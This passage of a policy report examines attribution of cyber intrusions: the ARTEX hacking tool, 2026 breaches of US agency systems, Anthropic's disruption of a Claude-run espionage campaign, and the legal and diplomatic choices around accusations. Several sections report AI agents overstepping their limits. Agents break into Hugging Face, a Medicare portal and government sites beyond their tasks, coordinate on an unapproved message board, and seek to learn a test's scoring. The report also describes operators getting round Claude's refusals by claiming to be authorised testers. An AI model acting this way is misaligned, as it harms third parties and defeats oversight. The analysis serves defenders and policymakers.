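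ARTEX leaves traces, though they are easy to change. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, lists bursts of rapid requests, accounts created within seconds, numbered file names, and the word "artex" in user agents, the lines of text that programs send to websites to identify themselves. An intruder can put any name in a user agent, removing "artex" to hide the tool or adding it to suggest ARTEX when using something else. The notice also lists many internet addresses from past attacks, with a warning that cloud companies may since have given them to innocent customers.

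ARTEX causes a deeper problem for attribution because it weakens the evidence from habits, which ODNI values most in its guide. When a person breaks into a network, the order of commands, favourite shortcuts and typing errors can all help to identify them. When agents do the work, those details come from the tool and the model, which thousands of people use. AI is also weakening the evidence from malware. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a report on a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of remote-control programs, and expects that grouping intrusions by who is behind them will become much harder.

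Attackers still make some choices themselves, such as which targets to attack, what goals to type into the control panel and which model to pay for. If an attacker leaves a panel open to the internet, investigators may be able to read those goals, which could reveal more than any command.

### The breach of an American analysis system

On 24 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that intruders had broken into a system used by the CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The system analyses open-source intelligence, meaning news, social media, commercial satellite images, purchased databases and other unclassified material. It does the same kind of work as the ministry's ceasefire assistant. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), the article as carried by The Straits Times, says the intrusion exposed some unclassified data but put no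 classified material at risk.

Unclassified data can still be valuable to a spy. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, quoted in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), said that an intruder who sees what analysts search for learns what interests the United States and what it is missing. An adversary could also use that knowledge to decide where to plant false stories. The officials in these accounts spoke only of exposed data, so it is not publicly known whether the intruders changed anything that analysts later read.

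The Times reported that investigators did not know who was responsible, but two people familiar with the matter said early signs suggested China. Those signs included a tool, ARTEX, that some of the Times' sources believed the hackers had used.

Two other breaches became public at about the same time. On 20 November the Agriculture Department confirmed that a cyber threat had forced it to take its farm payment systems offline. The same day, CNN reported an apparent breach of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to share information about suspects. President Trump appeared to confirm that breach the next day, saying "it's not good".

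By 4 December US officials were more confident, and told the *Times* that hackers tied to China had most likely carried out all three intrusions. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the *Times* report, reports slightly different levels of confidence. According to the summary, the officials were "quite confident" about the intelligence system, while officials and outside experts thought it likely that China-linked hackers had used ARTEX against the crime database.

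YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the evidence. The officials relied on the use of ARTEX, the choice of targets and other forensic details that they did not describe. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, contributed research on a server that the hackers appeared to be renting, where activity matched working hours in China.

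None of the published evidence is strong. Microsoft has seen six groups use ARTEX: two criminal gangs, two North Korean groups and two Chinese state groups. Finding the tool is therefore only slight evidence of Chinese involvement. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) connects one Chinese espionage campaign that used ARTEX with a group the company had already named. Cary told the *Times* that China's security services are often among the first to adopt a better hacking tool. But finding ARTEX in three breaches does not provide three separate clues to who was responsible. At most, it suggests that the same people were behind all three, and even that is uncertain because ARTEX has more than 1,600 known installations.

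The working hours are weaker evidence than they seem. Cambodia, where one of the criminal gangs that Microsoft tracks is based, is one hour behind Beijing, and North Korea is one hour ahead, so a working day in any of these places would look much the same in a server's logs. ARTEX can also run overnight with nobody present, so the hours may show only when somebody gave it new goals.

The targets only partly suggest a foreign spy agency. Such an agency would want to read the CIA's analysis system and a national database of suspects. Its motive for disrupting payments to farmers is less obvious, although it might have wanted the data and caused the outage by accident. Officials and researchers also told the *Times* that so many successful break-ins at once were unusual for Chinese operators. Automation could explain the number of break-ins, but it would explain it equally well if the attacker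 were any other user of ARTEX.

On the public evidence, China is only a reasonable first suspect. The officials may well know more. Intercepted communications or a source in Beijing would justify their growing confidence, and the officials would have good reason to keep either secret.

The officials have also answered only part of the fourth question, about the sponsor, and have not publicly answered the two before it. They have linked the intrusions to a rented server but have named no operator or organisation. "China-affiliated" could mean the Ministry of State Security, the People's Liberation Army or a contractor working for one of them. They have not published the forensic details, the alternatives they considered or a formal confidence level, and "quite confident" is not one of ODNI's three levels. As of 4 December, no US agency had made the accusation under its own name. In a notice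 the following day, the FBI attributed the wider campaign to "malicious cyber actors".

American agencies have been more specific in other cases. In August, the FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force named a group called QTFY, and the Justice Department identified a company in Nanjing that had run hacking platforms for China's security ministry and armed forces since at least 2018. In October, ten agencies from seven countries connected another set of government-linked hackers to a company, Integrity Technology Group, in the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). Investigators had followed the Nanjing company's work for years, whereas the November breaches were only weeks old.

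China denies the accusation. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, told the *Times* that China opposed the use of cybersecurity to "smear" it. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that China routinely rejects such claims. China would probably issue the same denial whether or not it was responsible, so the denial barely changes the probability that it was.

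China's complaint about missing evidence deserves more attention. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the August accusation "lacks evidence". The agencies had published a long technical report, but the Justice Department then had to correct its announcement because the hackers had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve without breaching them. Since a formal announcement can contain such an error, readers should be even more cautious about three breaches that officials have discussed only anonymously.

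### An attribution from an AI company's records

Most investigators start from the victim's network and work outwards, but an AI company whose model the hackers used can start with the hackers' own instructions. Anthropic did this in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude models in mid-September 2025. Over about ten days, it mapped the operation, closed accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. The operators had told Claude they worked for a security company and were carrying out authorised tests. They had split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical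 manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a few. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, technical details such as server addresses that defenders can look for on their own networks. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the same group had attacked anyone else, or connect the campaign with a group they already knew. The report also did not explain why Anthropic believed a state was behind it. Since the hackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools, the software would not have identified them. Critics added that Anthropic sells AI for cyber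 defence, and so benefits from publicity about AI attacks.

These criticisms apply to what Anthropic published, and they don't show that its conclusion was wrong. The company had evidence that a victim almost never has. It could read the operators' requests and their corrections when the model failed, and see which targets they considered but never attacked. It could also see their accounts, payment details and connection addresses. If the operators wrote in Chinese, kept regular hours and asked for documents of interest to one ministry, that would be in the company's records. Publishing this evidence could have taught the next group what to hide, although the server addresses from a finished campaign would have revealed little.

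The records are much more useful for identifying an operator than a sponsor. An AI company has no intercepted government communications, and it cannot see what the hackers do with another company's model. Just Security argues that the campaign fits the pattern of China's state-affiliated hacking groups, which work like businesses, attack many organisations and sell what they steal to government and commercial customers. That supports the attribution to China but weakens the case that the state ordered the campaign, because such a business might have chosen the 30 targets itself.

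Anthropic's evidence for a sponsor was therefore probably weaker than "high confidence" suggests, unless a government had privately confirmed the judgment. By contrast, the anonymous officials in the ARTEX case can draw on intelligence from inside China but may never see the operators' instructions. If the model's supplier and the government shared their evidence, each could check the other's conclusion.

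ARTEX users can switch between models from several companies, so a supplier may have less to share. The most popular models are Chinese, so American investigators may not get the records at all. Greig also describes an Amazon investigation of Chinese-linked groups that stole other people's keys to AI services and used them to pay for further thefts. In such a case, the supplier's records would lead to a genuine customer who was also a victim of the hackers.

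## Intrusions by AI agents that no one directed at the target

In several intrusions in 2026, AI agents broke into somebody else's system while working on a task that a company had set them. Nobody seems to have chosen the victim, whereas a person chooses the goals of an ARTEX attack or decides to use a stolen key. An investigator who considers only states, criminals and insiders will blame the wrong party for intrusions by such agents.

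Suppose somebody breaks into the foreign ministry's public archive two days before peace talks and copies files about artillery. The northern side has a motive, but the intruder could also be an AI agent that a student asked for a table of artillery spending since 1990. If the minister blames the north for such an accident, the talks could end. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports an August warning from former officials and security experts that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open US government networks to accidental breaches.

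### The Hugging Face break-in

On 8 July OpenAI began testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in real software. It launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that later helped investigate. On 11 July some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out two days later, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts.

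Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company noticed the break-in from a combination of security alerts, which it uses a language model to sort. Its staff then used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 logged events and reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first blocked the work, because the logs were full of attack commands and the models' safety rules could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. A ministry should have an open-weight model ready to run on its own machines before an incident occurs.

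Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to the police. It knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack but not who was running it. It suggested two possibilities, a commercial model with its safety rules bypassed or an open-weight model without any, but both were wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing internally with reduced refusals of hacking requests. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity inside the company. Although Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack, it could not name the source, so the public identification depended on OpenAI's investigation of itself.

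OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood work at its offices for six days, according to METR (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test. But according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's investigators concluded that the agents were trying to understand how the scoring program worked. Neither account mentions anyone telling the agents to attack Hugging Face.

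The investigators received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts recording what each agent read, wrote and did. A victim would not normally have such evidence. However, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited the inquiry to the attack on Hugging Face and did not give the investigators access to the internal model that was largely responsible. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Investigators should therefore compare transcripts with network logs that the agents could not write to.

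### Attempts on US and Canadian government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The agents had read public information, and OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC passwords or changed SEC data.

The same day, Transluce, an AI research lab in San Francisco, reported that AI agents, apparently from OpenAI, had made a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack a website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites of five US states. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI.

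On 30 September Transluce described attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada. An agent or agents had sent 899 queries about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them contained code that probed the search page for weaknesses, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026). The attempts took place on 9 June and on a day in May, which The Canadian Press gives as 28 May and Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) gives as 8 May. An investigator would need to establish the correct date before searching a developer's logs. Canadian officials found no indication that the agents had gained access.

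Transluce found data on the open web about OpenAI agents that others had already identified, and passed it to OpenAI. It noted that the tactics and dates in the Canadian case were consistent with activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but it did not "confidently attribute" the attempts. Other researchers search for the odd names that agents give themselves and the phrases they reuse. One online group, Swarmchasers, says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by this method, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

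Such methods can leave even the victim unsure whether an AI was involved. In May somebody flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with malicious uploads. RubyGems removed more than 500 packages and closed new registrations for four days. Researchers linked the campaign to OpenAI agents. But according to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI confirmed only that its agents had used the platform, and RubyGems could not confirm that an AI was the author.

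### Signs of an undirected agent, and how a state could fake them

A goal that makes no strategic sense is some evidence that nobody directed the intrusion. A spy agency has no obvious use for information about divorces in 1905, for example, or for the scoring rules of a test. Suppose the investigators of the archive break-in initially put the chance of an undirected agent at 25 per cent (odds of 1 to 3) and otherwise suspect a state. They then find that the intruder spent most of its time on the price of spare tyres for gun carriages. If they would expect such a pointless search in 60 per cent of undirected intrusions and 5 per cent of state operations, the finding multiplies the odds by 12, to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 per cent.

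But a state that has read about the Canadian case can add pointless searches to its own operation to disguise it. In that case, 886 harmless queries about divorces would have been good cover for 13 hostile ones. If this possibility raises the 5 per cent to 20 per cent, the odds rise only threefold, to 1 to 1.

A large number of parallel attempts is even weaker evidence. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but states use groups of agents too. Suspected China-linked hackers reportedly used several agents together to break into Taiwanese government systems from 1 to 4 July, and the AI Incident Database lists 85 compromised credentials. Skill does not help identify the attacker either. Anthropic (2026) wrote in September that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation, after it found a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy each running campaigns that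 would recently have required many experts. Researchers have also published agents' odd names and favourite phrases, so a forger can copy them.

The best evidence is usually in the developer's records, because they include the instruction that started the run. If a researcher asked for a table of spending and never mentioned the ministry, an accident becomes much more likely. However, a state can rent the same model through a front company and word its request as research. It can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, and then no developer has a record. If a developer searches its logs thoroughly and finds nothing, it has therefore ruled out only its own service as the source.

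### Identifiers and signed requests

One proposed remedy is to make agents identify themselves. The developer gives each agent a number, and a gateway on the developer's network adds that number and a digital signature to every web request. The signature covers the website's address and the time, which prevents replay attacks. The website checks the signature and records the number. If something goes wrong, the website's owner sends the number to the developer, who can find the agent's run in minutes. The number should mean nothing to anyone but the developer, or websites could use it to follow a person's research from site to site.

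An internet standard from 2024 sets out how to sign web requests, and OpenAI has used it for its public ChatGPT agent since 2025. As with the ministry's own agents, the gateway must hold the signing key, because an agent that holds the key may use it for something else.

Signatures mainly identify agents that behave as their developers intended. An agent that reaches the internet by a route its developer did not plan may bypass the gateway, and its requests will then look like anyone else's. If the ministry refused all unsigned requests to its archive, it would shut out the public, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. A valid signature also doesn't establish that an intrusion was accidental, since a foreign spy with a paid account gets one too. Signed requests would still help investigators trace honest mistakes quickly and concentrate on the remaining traffic.

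### Reporting by developers

An Australian case shows how slowly a report of an intrusion can be passed on without firm rules. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

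| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by this date | 92 |

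A duty to report would have shortened only part of this delay. With a five-day deadline from 12 August, OpenAI's email would have arrived on 17 August, 24 days sooner. But the company took up to 54 days to find the incident, in a review of "billions" of test and training runs. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an intrusion also gives it little reason to search thoroughly for intrusions. The duty should therefore include monitoring what agents send to outside systems.

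OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unexpected AI behaviour that falls short of a conventional security breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI has since introduced its own framework. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI's silence about an earlier incident proved that the rules must be mandatory, according to Fortune (2026).

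Existing reporting deadlines cover few cases. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. California's SB 53, also from 2025, allows 15 days and mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the copying of some health statistics might not count. But if a much broader duty required a notice about each visit, agencies would soon stop reading the notices, because most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by late September was routine research on public web pages. A rule could require companies to report attempted break-ins within a day and lesser misuse in a monthly list.

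### A contact point

OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff opened it about 36 hours later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of a general mailbox. Each government should have one office that answers at any hour, and each laboratory should have a duty engineer with the authority to stop a run. Governments and laboratories should exchange these contact numbers in advance and test them every month.

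The office also needs to check that the notices are genuine. An email saying "our model entered your server, please run this tool to check" is an obvious trick for a spy to try. Officials should call the laboratory on a number they already have before they open anything.

A contact list has to include organisations that test AI models as well as those that develop them. On 28 July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents being tested had taken action against real people and organisations. Even with testers included, the list cannot cover anonymous users of open-weight models.

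### What to ask a developer on the first day

The investigators should send the developer the exact times, network addresses and text of some of the hostile requests, but keep a few back. If the developer's logs also contain the ones they withheld, the match is hard to dispute. They should then ask for the following, in this order:

1. **Stop and preserve.** Halt any agents that are still active, and keep all transcripts, network logs, credentials and the exact model version. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI rebuilt a crashed service before the Hugging Face attack and wiped the agents' message board as a side effect.
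2. **The source.** Did the requests come from the developer's own staff, a customer or an outside tester? If it was a customer, could somebody have stolen the account?
3. **The instructions.** What was the original task, word for word, and what did any person tell the agents afterwards?
4. **The extent.** How many agents took part, and which other systems did they contact? Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter to OpenAI is a useful model, because Blumenthal (2026) asked for every incident and every website the agents had used to coordinate. It allowed 15 days for a reply, which is too long for a ministry with talks in two.
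5. **The damage.** What did the agents copy, change or leave behind? In the Australian case, the agent had created a small test file on the server.
6. **Earlier warnings.** What had the developer's monitoring flagged, when, and what did staff do about it?

A developer may need weeks to explain why its agents acted as they did, but it should be able to say within hours where the intrusion came from and what instructions the agents had. Those two answers matter most to a minister who is about to accuse someone.

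### Who ran it, who is liable and whether anyone meant it

These are separate questions, and the answer to one can mislead people about the others. For example, the operator may not be the developer. Scientific American reported that in the British case a government institute ran the agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An investigator who recognised Anthropic's model and looked no further would have blamed Anthropic for a government test.

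| Incident | Who ran the agents | Whose models | Did anyone choose the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | No known instruction |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI | No known instruction |
| British tests | AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI had not approved the actions |
| Library and Archives Canada | Unknown, possibly OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |

Legal responsibility depends on the country and the claim. Criminal laws against hacking usually require that a person intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when no one knew of it. Albanese said Australia would seek advice on whether any offence had occurred and whether to involve the federal police. A civil claim may require only carelessness, and the dispute is then about what the company knew. In a letter to OpenAI, the US congressman Greg Casar wrote that its agents had first crossed the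 company's internet boundary on 26 May, that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that testing had continued each time. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. If a government body runs the agents, international law normally holds the state responsible for what its agencies do, even when an official exceeds instructions. Nobody has yet tested whether this also applies when an AI agent exceeds its instructions.

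Intention is the hardest of the three to establish, because a person can want a break-in without ordering one. An official who knows that agents sometimes hack into systems to find answers could ask one for "everything available on the ministry's artillery". The instruction would look innocent in the developer's logs. The official's response to getting the files would be better evidence. Someone who had not wanted them would probably stop the agent and warn the ministry, while a spy would keep them and ask for more.

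## Publishing an attribution and responding to it

The ministry's investigators think there is a 71 per cent chance that the northern side ordered the change to the cable. The minister can keep that finding private, put it to the northern government, share it with allies or publish it. Intelligence officers can say what each option would reveal, but the choice is political. *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes attribution as political as well as technical and legal.

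### Keeping quiet, telling the accused, telling allies or publishing

Silence protects the sources and methods behind a finding. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, point out that an accusation can reveal what the accuser can see. The adversary may then abandon the machines through which the accuser or one of its allies was watching. Even explaining how the ministry found the altered cable would show the next intruder which checks to avoid. But silence leaves other victims without a warning, and a government that never objects may seem to accept the behaviour. The secret may also come out anyway, so a ministry that stays silent should have a statement ready. Canadian intelligence and the security company Kaspersky both tracked the same French espionage operation, so no single government could be sure of controlling the news.

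Telling the accused in private lets them stop without public humiliation, or explain that somebody hijacked their server. It also gives a guilty government time to destroy evidence. If the ministry later goes public, the accused may see that as an escalation.

Allies may have the missing evidence. In April 2018 British intelligence warned the Dutch that Russians might be about to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Dutch officers then caught four members of Russia's GRU near the organisation's headquarters, in a car with hacking equipment. Allies can also join an accusation, which makes it harder to dismiss. But a joint statement takes time to agree, and every government that knows the secret may leak it.

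Publishing an attribution warns potential victims and makes it easier to win support for sanctions. Anne Neuberger, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said that network owners fixed a flaw sooner when the agency told them a state was exploiting it. Publication hurts an attacker most if it exposes secret tools that took years to build, and does little harm to one who used a free program like ARTEX. But a public accusation is hard to withdraw, may prejudice a later trial, and can show other governments a method worth copying.

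The Dutch waited almost six months before publishing, then displayed the men's passports, their equipment and a taxi receipt for the trip from a GRU barracks to the airport. They lost little intelligence by doing so because they had caught the men in person. Egloff and Smeets note that this would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned it all by hacking the GRU's computers. The foreign ministry has a similar problem. It can safely publish the original cable and the altered one, but perhaps not how it knows that the northern intelligence service used the server last year.

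### Voluntary norms and binding law

The main international guidance is the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), which experts from 25 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, adopted by consensus. Under its norm 13(b), a state should consider "all relevant information" about an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences. The experts add that this can include the results of consulting the other states concerned. A victim state should also notify the state the activity is coming from. That state should acknowledge the notice, though doing so does not imply agreement.

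These norms are voluntary. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026) describes how UN negotiators came to treat them separately from international law, which is binding. Attribution falls under the law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in articles in 2001. Under those articles, a state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies, and for those of private hackers if it instructed them or if it directed or controlled the operation.

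Supporting a group is usually not enough to make a state legally responsible for what the group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses were committed. In 1999 an international criminal tribunal applied a looser test of "overall control" to an organised armed group, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

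The north is responsible if its intelligence service told a hacking company to change the cable. It probably isn't if the company did it unasked and hoped to sell the result, although it may have failed in a duty to stop hackers on its territory. Egloff and Smeets reproduce Jason Healey's ten-step scale, which runs from states that try to stop an operation to states that carry it out with their own forces. Legal responsibility begins somewhere in the middle, where a state suggests operational details or gives some help, and investigators seldom have good evidence of either.

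### How much proof is enough

States have not agreed on how sure a government must be before it accuses another. The UN experts wrote that accusations "should be substantiated" and that tracing an operation to a country's territory may not be enough. They did not say how strong the evidence should be or who should see it.

Criminal courts have clearer rules. Hinck and Maurer (2020) explain in *Persistent Enforcement* that US prosecutors need probable cause to charge a hacker and must be ready to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt at a public trial. Officials normally apply a lower standard to national security decisions, and intelligence that persuades a minister is often inadmissible in court or too secret to use there. The ICJ has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as grave as genocide, but it has never set a percentage for the certainty it requires in hacking cases. An attribution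 judged 71 per cent likely to be correct would fail in a criminal court but would meet the standard in many civil courts, which require only that a claim be more likely true than false.

A sensible government therefore requires more proof for a more severe response. It may expel a diplomat without proof, because expulsion is lawful in any case. Countermeasures are acts that would normally break international law, such as disabling servers in another country, and they are lawful only against a state that was responsible. A government that takes them against the wrong state itself breaks international law, even if the mistake was honest. Countermeasures must also be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and generally preceded by a demand to stop.

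### Between espionage and manipulation

Governments rarely treat spying as a breach of international law, because nearly all of them do it. Every country bans espionage at home, but international law largely does not address it in peacetime. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues observed in *Stateless Attribution* (2017) that the United States had not publicly accused China of stealing tens of millions of federal personnel records, although many people believed China had done it.

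Manipulating another government's decisions is different in principle, because states must not intervene in each other's internal affairs. The ICJ has held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion over something a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its foreign policy. Lawyers disagree about whether deception counts as coercion. A minister who acts on a forged cable has lost control of the decision, much as if somebody had made a threat. But governments have always misled one another, and the minister could have checked whether the cable was genuine.

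Interference with an AI system does not fit neatly into either category.

| What the adversary does | Nearest category | Why the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the assistant's files | Espionage | The same access may allow edits |
| Changes one word in a cable | Manipulation | Nobody threatened the minister or damaged a machine |
| Publishes a false article for the assistant to collect | Propaganda | The author may not have broken into anything |
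| Plants a backdoor in the model | Hidden function in a product | Its purpose may be unknown until it activates |

The backdoor is the hardest case. The UN norms call on states to prevent harmful hidden functions in technology products, and name backdoors as an example. But if the ministry finds a backdoor that has never been activated, it can't tell whether whoever planted it wanted to read cables or change them. If it assumes they wanted to change them, it may respond to ordinary spying as though it were an attack on the government's decisions. Another norm protects critical infrastructure that serves the public. Each state decides what counts as critical, so the ministry could add its assistant to the list, though other governments might not accept that an internal briefing tool serves the public.

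### What naming culprits has achieved

Supporters of public attribution argue that a rule has little force if nobody objects when a state breaks it. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* argues that repeated accusations can gradually establish which behaviour states will not accept. It uses data on official accusations from 2000 to 2023 and a case study of Iran's 2022 attack on Albania. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indicting Russia's Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit* adds that a detailed US indictment of GRU officers showed how much American investigators could find out about Russian operations. An adversary that expects to be caught may be more careful about what it tries.

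Sceptics answer that adversaries do expect to be caught, and carry on anyway. James Lewis, an expert on cyber policy quoted in OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work. Will Anything?* (2024), said of accused states that "they know you're not going to do anything". CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* also blames a lack of consequences, and notes that the UN Security Council is largely unable to agree on a response. Hinck and Maurer counted 24 US cases since 2014 against 93 foreigners with known or suspected state links. Police had arrested about six of them (6 per cent). In 2015, a year after the first charges, China agreed to stop stealing American commercial secrets, but the deal had broken down by late 2018.

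Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by graduate students, traced what eight prominent hacking groups did after companies or governments exposed them. Exposure often slowed a group for a while but rarely stopped it, and some groups may have come back with better tools. Two Chinese groups were exceptions. One was APT1, a Chinese army unit. After the security company Mandiant published a report on it in February 2013, the unit took 153 days to return to its normal level of activity. After the United States charged five of its members in May 2014, all its recognisable activity stopped.

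That result is weaker than it sounds because the students could see only public evidence. The army may have moved the same people to other units and given them new tools, which the study suggests a large state can do. The groups were also chosen for their prominence, so they may not be typical. Exposure seems to delay hacking groups and help defenders, but its effect on a state's willingness to hack seems either small or too slow to measure. The delay is probably shorter now that AI can help rebuild malware.

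### An independent body to judge the evidence

Governments choose when to accuse and often withhold the evidence, so the accused can always claim that the verdict was political. CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution* reports that in 2016 Microsoft proposed an intergovernmental body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to attribute cyberattacks. Davis and colleagues, in a study Microsoft paid for, wanted a body with no government members. The Internet Governance Project's *A Global Cyber Attribution Org* (2017) explains that this body would bring together technical experts from universities and companies with specialists in law and international policy. It would choose cases by a published procedure, use the same method and confidence scale each time, release its evidence, and leave punishment to others.

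This would fix two faults that Davis and colleagues found in investigations of major attacks. Investigators had no standard method for assessing evidence and no common measure of confidence. Readers still can't compare Anthropic's "high confidence" with the US officials' "quite confident".

The main objection is that states will not hand over their secrets. Davis and colleagues accept this and concede that the body could not decide some cases, but reply that private researchers have solved many other cases without intelligence agencies. In the ministry's case, though, the evidence that could settle the matter is an ally's recording of northern officers, which the ally would never give to an international panel. Without it, the panel would have only the tool and the server, and would be no surer than the ministry is now. The panel would also need to read confidential cables.

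A narrower task for an outside panel looks more practical. The panel could confirm that somebody changed the cable at 05:52 and that the connection came from a particular server, then say that it had not judged who gave the order. That would at least stop the northern side from claiming that the ministry had invented the incident.

### A declared policy for attacks on AI

Some specialists want the United States to announce in advance that it will respond to attacks on its AI systems. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what would do most for AI security. A national deterrence strategy ranked first among the resulting measures for importance, but was not among the ten most cost-effective. The strategy would have a detailed, mostly classified part to guide officials and a short public part to warn adversaries. It would cover theft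 of model weights, sabotage of AI infrastructure and coercion of staff, with responses such as sanctions.

Private companies own the most advanced models, so a foreign government may doubt that the United States would treat an attack on one as an attack on the country. Gekker and colleagues argue that without a stated policy, the United States may respond anyway and risk escalation without having prevented anything. Suppose a state considering a theft sees a 50 per cent chance of being detected, a 70 per cent chance of being identified if detected, and a 20 per cent chance of facing a response if identified. Its overall chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7 per cent. If a declared policy raised the chance of a response to 80 per cent, the overall chance would be 28 per cent.

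Such a policy would help less with problems like the ministry's. If victims notice only 10 per cent of quiet manipulations, the same calculation gives a 5.6 per cent chance of punishment even with the policy, so better detection would deter more than a stronger threat. Threats also cannot deter an AI agent that nobody directed, though they may make its developer more careful.

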